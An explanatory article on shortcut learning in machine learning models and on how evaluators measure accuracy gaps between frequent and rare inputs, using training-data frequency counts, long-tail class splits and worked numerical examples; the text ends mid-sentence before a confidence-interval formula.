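# Comparing model behaviour on frequent and rare inputs to detect shortcuts

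## What is a shortcut, and why does average accuracy hide it?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like a model's training data but fails when a correlation in those data no longer holds. A model that follows a shortcut can do very well on a standard test and then fail on inputs that look much the same to a person. To find shortcuts, evaluators break a model's score into parts. They may compare its accuracy on frequent and rare inputs, or on familiar data and data that differ from the training data in a known way.

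In a typical case of shortcut learning, a chest X-ray classifier detected pneumonia well in scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. The model had learned to tell which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could make fairly good predictions without learning much about pneumonia. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped this and many similar failures under that name, and the terms "shortcut" and "intended solution" come from the paper. Its examples are image classifiers and early language models, so it is useful for definitions but not as evidence of how current models behave.

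### Training, testing and accuracy

During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Developers keep other examples back as a test set, and accuracy is the share of test items that the model answers correctly. They usually make the two sets by dividing one collection at random. This makes the test set in-distribution, meaning that its items come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write this condition as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the right answer. A shifted test set has a different distribution from the training data, and the evaluator knows how they differ. For example, all the medical scans in the test set may come from a hospital that supplied no training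 data. Papers mostly use "i.i.d." for in-distribution data and "out-of-distribution" or "OOD" for shifted data.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. Later, safety training teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. The two stages use different data, so an input that is common in one may be rare in the other. Calling an input "rare" therefore means little without saying which data it is rare in.

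### Four nested kinds of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before. Their example is a toy task where a model must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. For example, "answer 'star' whenever the picture contains a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because moons contain white pixels too. A smaller set contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these work only on that data, such as a rule that stores every training picture with its label and is no help with a new picture. This is overfitting, and an ordinary in-distribution test reveals it.

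A still smaller set of rules also passes the in-distribution test. In the toy task, this set includes at least three rules. A model could go by shape, by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars, or by location, since in the training pictures the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The innermost set contains the intended rule, here shape, which still works when the objects move or change size. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but is not the intended rule.

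Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer network on these pictures, and it easily sorted new ones with the same layout. Its performance fell to random guessing once location no longer went with category, because it had learned to sort by location. All three rules give the same answers on the training pictures, so training did not penalise the location rule, and an in-distribution test could not have detected it. A shifted test also has to break the right correlation. Pictures with randomised sizes would have exposed a network that counted pixels, but this one would have passed. The model's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. A convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over an image.

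The intended rule depends on what the evaluator wants. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) discusses a widely used set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, in which most waterbirds have water behind them. A model that judges by the background is taking a shortcut if the task is to recognise the bird. If the task were to recognise the habitat, the background would be the proper evidence and the bird would be a distraction. The paper also distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, which other writers often conflate. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Some spurious correlations, like the one between waterbirds and water, exist in the world. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird pictures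 carried a photographer's signature. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a single formal definition of a shortcut. One recent attempt, in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but after deployment it carries none. A model that relies on the spurious part is taking a shortcut. This precise definition explains why a model would use the spurious part, but taken literally, it excludes the stars and moons example. Shape alone determines the category in those pictures, so location adds no information beyond shape, yet the network still learned to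 use location. The looser definition, a rule that fails when a correlation ends, covers both cases.

### Rare inputs and the long tail

Exceptions to a useful correlation are usually uncommon. If half the waterbirds in the training photographs stood on land, water would be a poor clue. This is why rare inputs are worth examining, and real data contain a great many of them.

The best-known description of this is Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word in a body of text occurs about 1/n times as often as the most common one. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of the text and "of", the second most common word, about 3.5%. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* (Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon, 2023) cites a figure of 0.3% of English word types accounting for half of all word occurrences. The law is an approximation. *Large-Scale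 Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions on more than 30,000 texts, and one version fitted over 40% of them.

The rest of the distribution is the long tail, the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share. If 50,000 kinds of item follow Zipf's law exactly, the top 100 account for about 46% of everything drawn. The 49,000 kinds ranked below the first thousand account for about 34%, although each turns up at most once in 11,000 draws on average. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used the same distribution and found that in a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the items would be the only one of their kind. He was interested in subpopulations within a category more than in words. For example, "bird" covers many species, which people photograph close up, in foliage or against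 the sky, and a model's training data may include some of these combinations only once or not at all.

Collecting more data does not eliminate the tail of rare items, because a larger sample also includes new items that occur only once. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) makes this point for language models in particular. Even large current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

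Du and colleagues reviewed shortcut learning in language models, mostly older ones with under a billion parameters, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Many of these models answered "contradiction" whenever the input contained a word like "never" or "no". They relied on frequent words, which were typically the shortcut words, and learned the rare words in the tail of the distribution poorly.

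### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, and tells them apart mostly by background. In 900 photographs, the shortcut-consistent inputs, the background matches the bird's type. In the other 100, the shortcut-conflicting inputs, it doesn't match, because a waterbird stands on land or a landbird has water behind it. The model gets 98% of the consistent photographs right (882) and 30% of the conflicting ones (30). Its overall accuracy is 912 out of 1,000, or 91.2%.

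The model is less accurate than a coin toss on the conflicting photographs, even though its average accuracy looks good. On a leaderboard, it would rank above a model that scored 91% on both kinds of photograph. The problem gets worse as conflicting photographs become rarer. If only 10 photographs in 1,000 conflict, a model that gets all 10 wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy, which is about the margin of error for a test of that size. A larger in-distribution test set narrows the margin of error, but conflicting photographs remain just as rare because the test set has the same proportions as the training data.

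Averages over shifted data can mislead in the same way. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,800 chest X-ray models trained for the study and tested on images from a source outside the training data. Across all the new images, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better, with a correlation of 0.86. A search procedure then found a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images on which the order reversed and the correlation was −0.60. We would expect this if the better models owed part of their score to a correlation that failed in the new data. Because the procedure searches for the worst subset, some of the reversal might be an accident of the search, but the researchers checked the selected images on models that weren't used to select them. Difficulty does not explain the reversal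 either, since the correlation was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong. How much an average hides varies widely between datasets. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a reversal was only 6% of the shifted data.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from recent frontier models, though it uses the word "shortcut" differently. It examined whether the models derived their answers to hard science and mathematics problems or reached them by guessing, enumeration or numerical search. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct were not derived. These methods are ways of working through a single problem and need not involve a learned correlation, so they are not shortcuts in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, but a score based on final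 answers also hides them. The figures come from an automatic judge that agreed with human experts on about three-quarters of 300 solutions and flagged slightly fewer overall (32.4% against 35.2%), so the totals are more trustworthy than any single verdict.

### Three gaps

An evaluator can split the score in three ways, and each gives a gap in percentage points.

| Gap | How to calculate it | What it measures |
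|---|---|---|
| Conflict gap | Accuracy on shortcut-consistent inputs minus accuracy on shortcut-conflicting inputs | Dependence on one suspected cue |
| Shift gap | In-distribution accuracy minus accuracy on a shifted test set | Loss under one known change in the data |
| Frequency gap | Accuracy on frequent inputs minus accuracy on rare inputs | Loss as inputs become less common |

The bird model has a conflict gap of 68 points. To calculate it, the evaluator must already suspect that the model relies on the background and be able to sort the photographs by background. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a recent version of this test for robots that act on written instructions and camera images. In the training data, task A appears with one irrelevant visual cue and task B with another. The test swaps the cues and counts how often the robot attempts the task associated with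 the cue instead of the one in the instruction.

The same bird model can have almost any shift gap, depending on the shifted set. If half of the new photographs conflict, its accuracy drops to 64% and the shift gap is 27.2 points. If the new photographs are only brighter, and one in ten still conflicts, the gap may be zero. Researchers commonly find that models which do better in-distribution also do better on shifted data, a pattern they call *accuracy on the line*. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this pattern is an artefact of shifted test sets that leave the harmful correlations in place, although some have read it as a sign that shortcuts do little harm.

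The frequency gap can miss a shortcut. If an evaluator groups the photographs into common and rare species, and one in ten photographs of every species has a conflicting background, the model scores 91.2% on both groups. The frequency gap is then zero, even though the model judges nearly every bird by its background. A gap can also appear without a shortcut, because a model may do badly on rare species if it has seen too few examples to learn what they look like. The advantage of the frequency gap is that the evaluator doesn't have to guess the cue in advance, but it does require a count of how often each kind of input occurred in the training data.

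## How often has a model seen an input?

An evaluator has to decide what to count before measuring how often an input occurs in a model's training data. Few test questions appear there word for word, so researchers usually count part of the question or a class of questions it belongs to. The same question can count as frequent or rare depending on that choice.

### What to count

The smallest unit that evaluators commonly count is a word. They can also count mentions of an entity (a particular person, place or thing) under all its names. Counting how often two terms occur close together, such as a country and its capital, gives a rough idea of how often the text connects them. Larger units include a whole problem, a type of task such as multiplication, and a way of phrasing a request, such as a question in slang.

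In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) used several of these counts to study arithmetic in early language models. For the question "What is 23 times 18?", whose answer is 414, they could count how often 23 occurs in the training data, how often 23 and 18 occur within five words of each other, and how often 23 and 414 do. The table below compares this question with another, using invented counts to show how the question that ranks as more frequent can change with the count used.

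| What the evaluator counts | 23 × 18 = 414 | 50 × 37 = 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | 40 million | 90 million |
| Both numbers within five words | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| The first number and the answer within five words | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| The whole question, word for word | 15 | 4 |

Counting single numbers makes 23 × 18 the rarer question, because 50 is more common than 23. Counting pairs makes it the more common one, because 18 and 23 are both days of the month and often occur together in dates. Counting answers makes it the rarer one again, because the other question's answer, 1850, is also a year. Only the last row is limited to text about multiplication, and its numbers are too small to rank many questions reliably.

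Both questions have the same task type and phrasing, so counting how often either appears would not distinguish the questions. In a second test, Razeghi and colleagues changed the phrasing but kept the counts for the numbers the same. They replaced the word "times" with a # sign and left the model to work out the operation from examples. After seeing two examples, GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021, got 35.9% of the ordinary multiplications right, but only 3.1% of those with the # sign. The unusual sign is probably only part of the reason, since the model also had to work out the operation.

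In such studies, "rare" means less frequent than the other inputs tested. Razeghi and colleagues chose the first number in each problem from the 200 most frequent numbers in the data, and even the rarer ones occurred millions of times.

### Counting in an open corpus

An exact count requires the model's training text, which few developers publish. Researchers therefore work mostly with open models whose training data are public, such as Pythia and OLMo. Pythia was trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text.

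The evaluator starts with a list of names. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted mentions of countries in OLMo 2's training data and added up variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". Some variants are ambiguous. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, took aliases from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which lists "us" as an alias of the United States of America. Counting "us" would include every use of the pronoun, so they had another language model, GPT-4.1, remove ambiguous aliases. They also had to avoid counting a mention twice when one name contains another.

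Searching trillions of words from start to finish for every name would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. The program sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and stores their starting positions. For the text "aabaca", the sorted suffixes are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The first four begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times. Matches are always next to each other in the sorted list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and last. Sorting a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process, took about two days on one machine. After that, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

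Raw counts from different corpora are not comparable. In an example from infini-gram's documentation, the phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, an open corpus. The documentation of a related tool, infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, gives 3,202,538 for the DCLM corpus and 893,632 for a single web crawl from 2025. Dividing a count by the size of its corpus gives a rate. RedPajama has about 1.39 trillion tokens according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, so the phrase occurs about 1.7 times per million tokens.

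Because frequencies vary so widely, researchers usually take their logarithm. For words, a common version is the Zipf scale:

Zipf value = log₁₀(occurrences per million words) + 3

A word that occurs once per million words has a value of 3 on the Zipf scale, and each further point means a tenfold increase in frequency. "The" makes up nearly 7% of the Brown Corpus, which gives it a value of about 7.8. The same logarithmic scale also works for entities. Chan and colleagues found 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg, a 65-fold difference, or 1.8 points.

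When counting how often two terms appear together, the evaluator also has to choose a window, which is the largest distance allowed between them. A five-word window is enough to catch "23 times 18 is 414" but not a worked solution that takes several lines. A full-page window would catch the solution, but also many pages where the two numbers are unrelated. Users of infini-gram can set the window size in tokens.

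A count for the whole corpus also overstates what a model had seen partway through training. Chan and colleagues tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, and counted only the text each had processed by then. In the ordinary text for their own small models, the most frequent country had 165,998 mentions and the least frequent had 26. A tenth of the way through that text, a model would have seen the rarest country two or three times, or perhaps not at all. These models went through their data twice, and each pass adds to the exposure.

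### The entity or its name?

Adding up the counts for all of an entity's names treats the names as interchangeable, but language models do not always respond to them the same way. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked models about the same facts under different names. The largest Pythia model, Pythia-12B, correctly said that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered "actor" when asked the occupation of Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. In a preliminary test of 14,489 pairs of questions, it got one question right and the other wrong in 23.7% of the pairs.

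The researchers then counted mentions with an entity linker, a program that works out which entity a piece of text refers to. Entity frequency is the number of mentions under any name, and surface-form frequency is the number under the exact name in the question. Since the two counts usually rise together, Nishida and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly one count is related to accuracy when the other is held constant. The table gives the results for two of the ten models in this analysis.

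| Model | Name in the question | Entity frequency | Surface-form frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Wikipedia article title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Another name | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Wikipedia article title | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Another name | 0.065 | 0.114 |

When the question used the title of the Wikipedia article, only the entity count helped predict accuracy. If two people appear equally often under their usual names, models tend to know more about the one the text also mentions under other names. When the question used a less common name, the frequency of that exact name also helped, and for OLMo 2 32B it mattered more than the entity count. An evaluator who tests models with abbreviations or pseudonyms therefore needs both counts.

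All these correlations are weak. Even with nothing else held constant, entity frequency had a correlation of only 0.22 with Pythia-12B's accuracy, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between questions. The analysis also excludes the rarest names. The researchers dropped cases with a count of zero because the linker may have missed the name. For the Pile, this left 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name.

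### Unigram cross-entropy

An evaluator may also want one number for how familiar the words of a whole test are. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, use unigram cross-entropy, or UCE:

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the word w's share of all words in the test, and P(w) is its share of all words in the training corpus. The sum runs over every distinct word in the test, and the result is in bits. Suppose a test contains only two distinct words, which appear equally often. If each makes up a thousandth of the corpus, the UCE is about 10 bits. If one makes up only a millionth, the UCE rises to about 15 bits. A word that never occurs in the corpus would make the result infinite, so Kim and colleagues give it a count of one.

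UCE equals H(Q) + D_KL(Q‖P). The first term, the entropy of the test's words, is the same for every corpus. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when words occur in the same proportions in the test and the corpus. UCE can therefore rank several corpora against one test, but not tests against each other, because their entropies differ.

Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on samples of four web corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. They trained the smallest models on 8.5 billion tokens, the medium ones on 26 billion and the largest on 60 billion. One corpus, OpenWebText, was large enough only for the smallest size. The table shows two of the benchmarks: ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where a model picks the best continuation of a passage.

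| Corpus | ARC-Easy: UCE | ARC-Easy: accuracy at 400M, 1.33B and 3.36B parameters | HellaSwag: UCE | HellaSwag: accuracy at the same sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 57.0%, 65.9%, 73.7% | 11.21 | 31.7%, 40.2%, 46.6% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 51.6%, 63.2%, 70.2% | 11.06 | 31.9%, 40.8%, 48.5% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 45.2%, 54.6%, 60.8% | 11.04 | 32.3%, 41.3%, 49.0% |
| OpenWebText | 11.75 | 43.0% (400M only) | 11.29 | 28.9% (400M only) |

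Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, did best on ARC-Easy, and those trained on C4 did best on HellaSwag. UCE predicted both orders, which a single ranking of the corpora by quality could not do. The orders did not fully match on SWAG, another test of choosing continuations, although the paper reports a match on every benchmark. OpenWebText had a slightly lower UCE than C4 on SWAG (11.23 against 11.24 bits) but also a lower accuracy (40.4% against 41.5%). The match on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, means little because every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

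The four corpora differ in more than their word frequencies, so Kim and colleagues also varied UCE within a single corpus. They trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on the 20% of FineWeb-Edu documents whose words best matched seven benchmarks. These models averaged 61.9% accuracy on those benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for models trained on randomly selected documents. On four other benchmarks, the averages were 43.4% and 42.6%, a difference within the variation between training runs. This is better evidence that matching the training data to a test helps, but documents with matching words probably have matching topics too, so word frequency may not be the cause.

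UCE ignores word order. The model trained on the corpus with the lowest UCE scored 61.0% on a grammar test, while the models trained on the other two corpora scored 80.5% and 80.9%. For the same reason, a request made of common words has a low UCE even if nobody has made it before.

### Estimating frequency when the data are secret

When a model's training data is undisclosed, an evaluator has to estimate how often the model has seen an input. The simplest proxy is a published list of word frequencies, compiled from sources such as books, film subtitles or websites. A list based on subtitles will underestimate how often terms from science and computer code appear in the training data of many language models, where they are common. Even large web corpora differ. Kim and colleagues compared word frequencies on a scale from 0, for identical proportions, to 1, for no words in common. DCLM and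 OpenWebText were 0.023 apart, and FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText 0.056, while two halves of the same corpus differed by at most 0.0015.

To estimate how often a model has seen an entity, researchers often use views of the entity's Wikipedia page. Mozafari and colleagues checked this proxy against real counts in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3 models. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types, such as people and products, and kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent of each type. They counted page views only up to the end of 2024, when the training data end, because later news can make a page popular without affecting what the model saw. They also asked the models which of two entities was more popular, for every pair within a type, and turned the answers into a ranking. The table shows how well each ranking matched the real counts, as a rank correlation averaged over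 the five types.

| Entities | Wikipedia page views | Comparisons by OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| The 1,000 rarest | 0.101 | 0.308 |
| The 1,000 most frequent | 0.408 | 0.509 |

Page views separate very common entities from very rare ones, but they barely help rank the rare ones. For rare people and places, the correlation was practically zero. The correlation for all 2,000 entities is probably higher than it would be for a normal sample, because the researchers left out the entities in the middle, which are the hardest to place. An evaluator can reasonably use page views to form two broad groups, but not to divide the rare entities into finer ones.

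The model's own comparisons did somewhat better, which suggests that a language model can give a rough measure of frequency. Internal signals, such as the probability a model gives to a name, can also indicate how familiar the name is. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, compared page views with internal signals of familiarity in 22 open models and found an average rank correlation of 0.70. The two proxies broadly agree, but this doesn't show that either matches the real counts. A name's probability also depends on its length and spelling, so an obscure person called John Smith may score as more familiar than a well-known person with an unusual name.

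Page views exist only for subjects with a Wikipedia page. A model can assign a probability to any text, including a whole request, but these two studies checked only the names of entities.

### What pretraining counts leave out

Even an exact count of the pretraining data can miss text that a model learned from later. After pretraining, OLMo 2 is trained on a different mixture of data in a stage called mid-training. Nishida and colleagues therefore tested versions saved before that stage. Mozafari and colleagues counted the mid-training data, but the models they tested had also been trained to follow instructions, and they did not count the data used for that training.

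Synthetic data, which developers generate with programs or other models, can have a large effect even in small amounts. Chan and colleagues trained models of 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, and replaced a small part of it with generated sentences that compared the areas of two countries. The models never learned to make the comparison with no such sentences or with about 100,000 tokens of them, but they began to with about a million tokens, or 0.1% of the data. The generated sentences mentioned countries in the same proportions as the ordinary text, so an evaluator who counted only country names would have seen almost no difference between the training sets, even though the task had become more frequent. The sentences had the same wording as the test, however, so less closely matched data might have a weaker effect.

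Synthetic data can also make rare entities much less rare. In the same experiments, the most mentioned country appeared 6,800 times as often as the least mentioned one. When the generated 0.1% covered all countries equally, that ratio fell to 320. Page views or counts from an ordinary web corpus would not show this change.

Safety training adds to the problem, because the developer may not publish the data for it. Kim and colleagues did not test whether UCE still predicts accuracy after safety training. Adding the counts from all stages would not be enough, because later stages use different amounts of data and different objectives, so an example there may not have the same effect as one in pretraining.

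## How is the gap between frequent and rare inputs calculated?

A frequency gap is easiest to calculate in image recognition, where an evaluator can measure a class's frequency by counting the training images with its label.

### Many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot classes

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, made a long-tailed training set called ImageNet-LT by removing images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-LT has about 115,800 images in 1,000 classes, with between 5 and 1,280 images per class. They reported accuracy separately for many-shot classes (more than 100 training images each), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (fewer than 20).

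Their test set was balanced, with equal numbers of images from every class. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) counts 136 few-shot classes in ImageNet-LT. At 19 images each, these classes would supply at most 2,584 training images, or about 2% of the total. They would make up the same small share of a test set with the training data's proportions, but they make up 13.6% of a balanced one.

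The split was meant to show which classes a training method helps, since most earlier methods focused on either the common classes or the rare ones. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-LT for a plain network, an earlier method called Lifted Loss, and the paper's new method.

| Method | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes | Many-shot minus few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 40.9% | 10.7% | 0.4% | 20.9% | 40.5 points |
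| Lifted Loss | 35.8% | 30.4% | 17.9% | 30.8% | 17.9 points |
| New method | 43.2% | 35.1% | 18.5% | 35.6% | 24.7 points |

The plain network almost never recognised a few-shot class, which you can't tell from its overall score of 20.9%. The gap in the last column can also be misleading, because Lifted Loss has the smallest gap but is less accurate than the new method in all three groups. Its gap is small partly because it scored 5.1 points lower than the plain network on common classes. An evaluator should therefore report the accuracy of each group along with the gap.

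Researchers still report these three groups, for example in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025), but the cut-offs are conventions. In a face recognition test in the 2019 paper, "many-shot" meant at least five similar faces in the training data. In that test, the plain network scored 84.6% on faces with one similar training image and 80.6% on many-shot faces, so accuracy does not always fall steadily as inputs become rarer.

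### The top tenth minus the bottom tenth

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so Razeghi and colleagues grouped arithmetic questions by the numbers in them. They tested GPT-J-6B and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile, and counted every whole number of up to six digits in that corpus. There were eleven tasks: addition, multiplication, a version of each with a # sign in place of the operation, and seven conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes. For multiplication, the method worked like this:

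1. Take a first number below 100, such as 23, and count how often it occurs in the Pile.
2. Ask the model to multiply it by each number from 1 to 50. Do this with five random selections of solved examples in the prompt, and average the results to get one accuracy for 23.
3. Do the same for the other first numbers.
4. Rank the first numbers by frequency and compare the two ends of the ranking.

The formula for the gap is:

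Δ = Acc(top 10%) − Acc(bottom 10%)

Here Acc is the average accuracy for the numbers in each group. Each arithmetic task had 5,000 questions, 50 for each of 100 first numbers, so each end of the ranking contained ten numbers. The researchers also ranked questions by how often the two numbers, or the first number and the answer, occurred close together. The table shows the results for GPT-J-6B with two solved examples in the prompt.

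| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Multiplication with # | 3.1% | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Addition with # | 7.8% | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |

A gap of 77.6 points means the model got at least 77.6% of multiplications right for the most frequent numbers and at most 22.4% for the least frequent, so the overall accuracy of 35.9% doesn't match the accuracy for either group.

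Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times, so the gap is between very common numbers and extremely common ones. It could be different for numbers that are rare in absolute terms. Razeghi and colleagues deliberately chose common numbers so that the models should represent them reliably, which makes it unlikely that the models failed to recognise them. However, a number can occur millions of times and still seldom appear in a multiplication.

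The size of the gap also depends on the choice of questions. The published version of the study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022), used numbers from 0 to 99 for both operands, which doubled the number of questions. With two solved examples, the gap was 69.2 points for multiplication (25.5% accuracy) and 29.2 points for addition (80.6% accuracy). In the earlier version, the addition gap was only 16.8 points for the same model.

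In the published version, the researchers also tested whether the model had memorised the frequent questions. They removed combinations of two numbers and an answer on which the model's accuracy averaged more than 85%, and accuracy on the rest still depended strongly on frequency. This check is rough because high accuracy doesn't prove memorisation. The researchers did not claim that frequency caused the gap, because they had not ruled out other differences between the questions.

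### Ceilings and floors

The model's overall accuracy limits how large the gap can be. If each group contains a tenth of the questions and overall accuracy is A%, the gap can be at most 10 × A points when A is below 10, and at most 10 × (100 − A) points when A is above 90. Between those values, any gap up to 100 points is possible.

GPT-J-6B got 3.1% of the multiplications with the # sign right. Even if every correct answer had been in the top tenth, the gap could not have exceeded 31 points, so the actual gap of 14.1 points is not evidence that frequency mattered less there than in ordinary multiplication. The same limit may explain why the two smaller models, which were less accurate, showed a weaker effect of frequency.

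Near-perfect accuracy limits the gap in the same way. To convert decades to years, the model only has to add a zero. With two examples in the prompt, it scored 76.5%, and the gap was 38.8 points when the researchers ranked questions by the number and the unit together. With eight examples, it scored 99.6% and the gap was zero. At that accuracy, the gap could not have been more than 4 points, so a harder task would better test whether frequency still mattered.

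Very low scores also make the gap erratic. With no examples in the prompt, the model answered only one of 79 conversions from minutes to seconds correctly (1.3%). The gap was zero under two ways of counting frequency and 12.5 points under a third. One correct answer in a group of eight is 12.5%, so the gap probably came from that single answer.

When accuracy is close to 100%, error rates are often more informative. Suppose the addition gap of 16.8 points came from accuracies of 98% on frequent numbers and 81.2% on rare ones. The error rate would then rise from 2% to 18.8%, more than nine times as high. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) instead reports a relative drop, (t − h)/h, where h is performance on frequent inputs and t is performance on rare ones. A fall from 90% to 60% and a fall from 30% to 20% are both relative drops of a third, although the gaps are 30 and 10 points. The relative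 drop is useful for comparing tasks with low scores, but it adds little when accuracy is close to 100%, since a fall from 98% to 81.2% is a relative drop of only 17%.

The scoring rule can also change the gap. *In Search of the Long-Tail* counted a model as right about a statement only if it answered all 13 versions of the question correctly. Suppose a model gets each version right 99% of the time for frequent statements and 95% for rare ones, and its mistakes are independent. It would be counted as right about 88% of the frequent statements and 51% of the rare ones, so a gap of 4 points per version becomes a gap of about 36 points per statement.

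### Fixed bins, quantiles and regression

The image recognition groups are fixed bins, whose boundaries the evaluator sets in advance. The advantage is that "fewer than 20 training images" means the same thing in every test. For language models, where counts vary much more, each bin often covers a tenfold range. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, then grouped the questions into bins of 1 to 10 such documents, 10 to 100, and so on. Fixed bins can end up nearly empty, so the researchers left bins with fewer than 500 questions off the ends of their graphs.

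Razeghi and colleagues used quantiles, which divide the items into groups of equal size. They chose the top and bottom 10% because the measure is simple and intuitive. Quantiles avoid empty groups, but their boundaries depend on the test set. The rarest 10% of items in one test may be more common than the most common 10% in another, so gaps from different tests are hard to compare. The formula also leaves out the middle 80% of items, although the paper includes graphs of the full range.

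The long tail has no agreed boundary. *TailNLG* (2026), which tests how well models turn database entries into sentences, counts the facts the database holds about each entity and sets the boundary with a method it calls a Pareto cut-off. This places London and Google among the frequent entities and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel in the tail.

Regression needs no boundary, because it uses the frequency of every item. A common form is logistic regression:

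ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀(frequency) + c × length

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The program chooses a, b and c to fit the results. If b is 0.5, a tenfold increase in frequency multiplies the odds by about 1.65. This would raise accuracy from 50% to 62%, but only from 90% to 94%, so the model allows for the fact that accuracy can't exceed 100%. The last term accounts for length, and the evaluator can add other terms.

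Chan and colleagues used logistic regression to study how language models compare the areas of two countries. They used the logarithm of the ratio between the countries' counts, the countries' positions in the question and their true areas to predict which country a model would choose. They then removed one of these predictors at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. Because they predicted the model's choice rather than whether it was correct, they could see whether the model tended to choose the more frequent country even when it was smaller.

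A single slope can hide a sudden jump or a reversal like the one in the face recognition test. A graph of accuracy in several bins shows such patterns, so it is a useful addition to the regression.

### A worked example with a confidence interval

Suppose an evaluator tests a model with one question about each of 440 towns. Of these towns, 400 appear more than 10,000 times each in the training data, and the other 40 appear fewer than 100 times each. The model answers 340 of the 400 frequent questions correctly (85%) and 26 of the 40 rare ones (65%), so the frequency gap is 20 percentage points.

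With other towns of the same kinds, the result would have been slightly different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true gap, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a difference, which for two proportions is:

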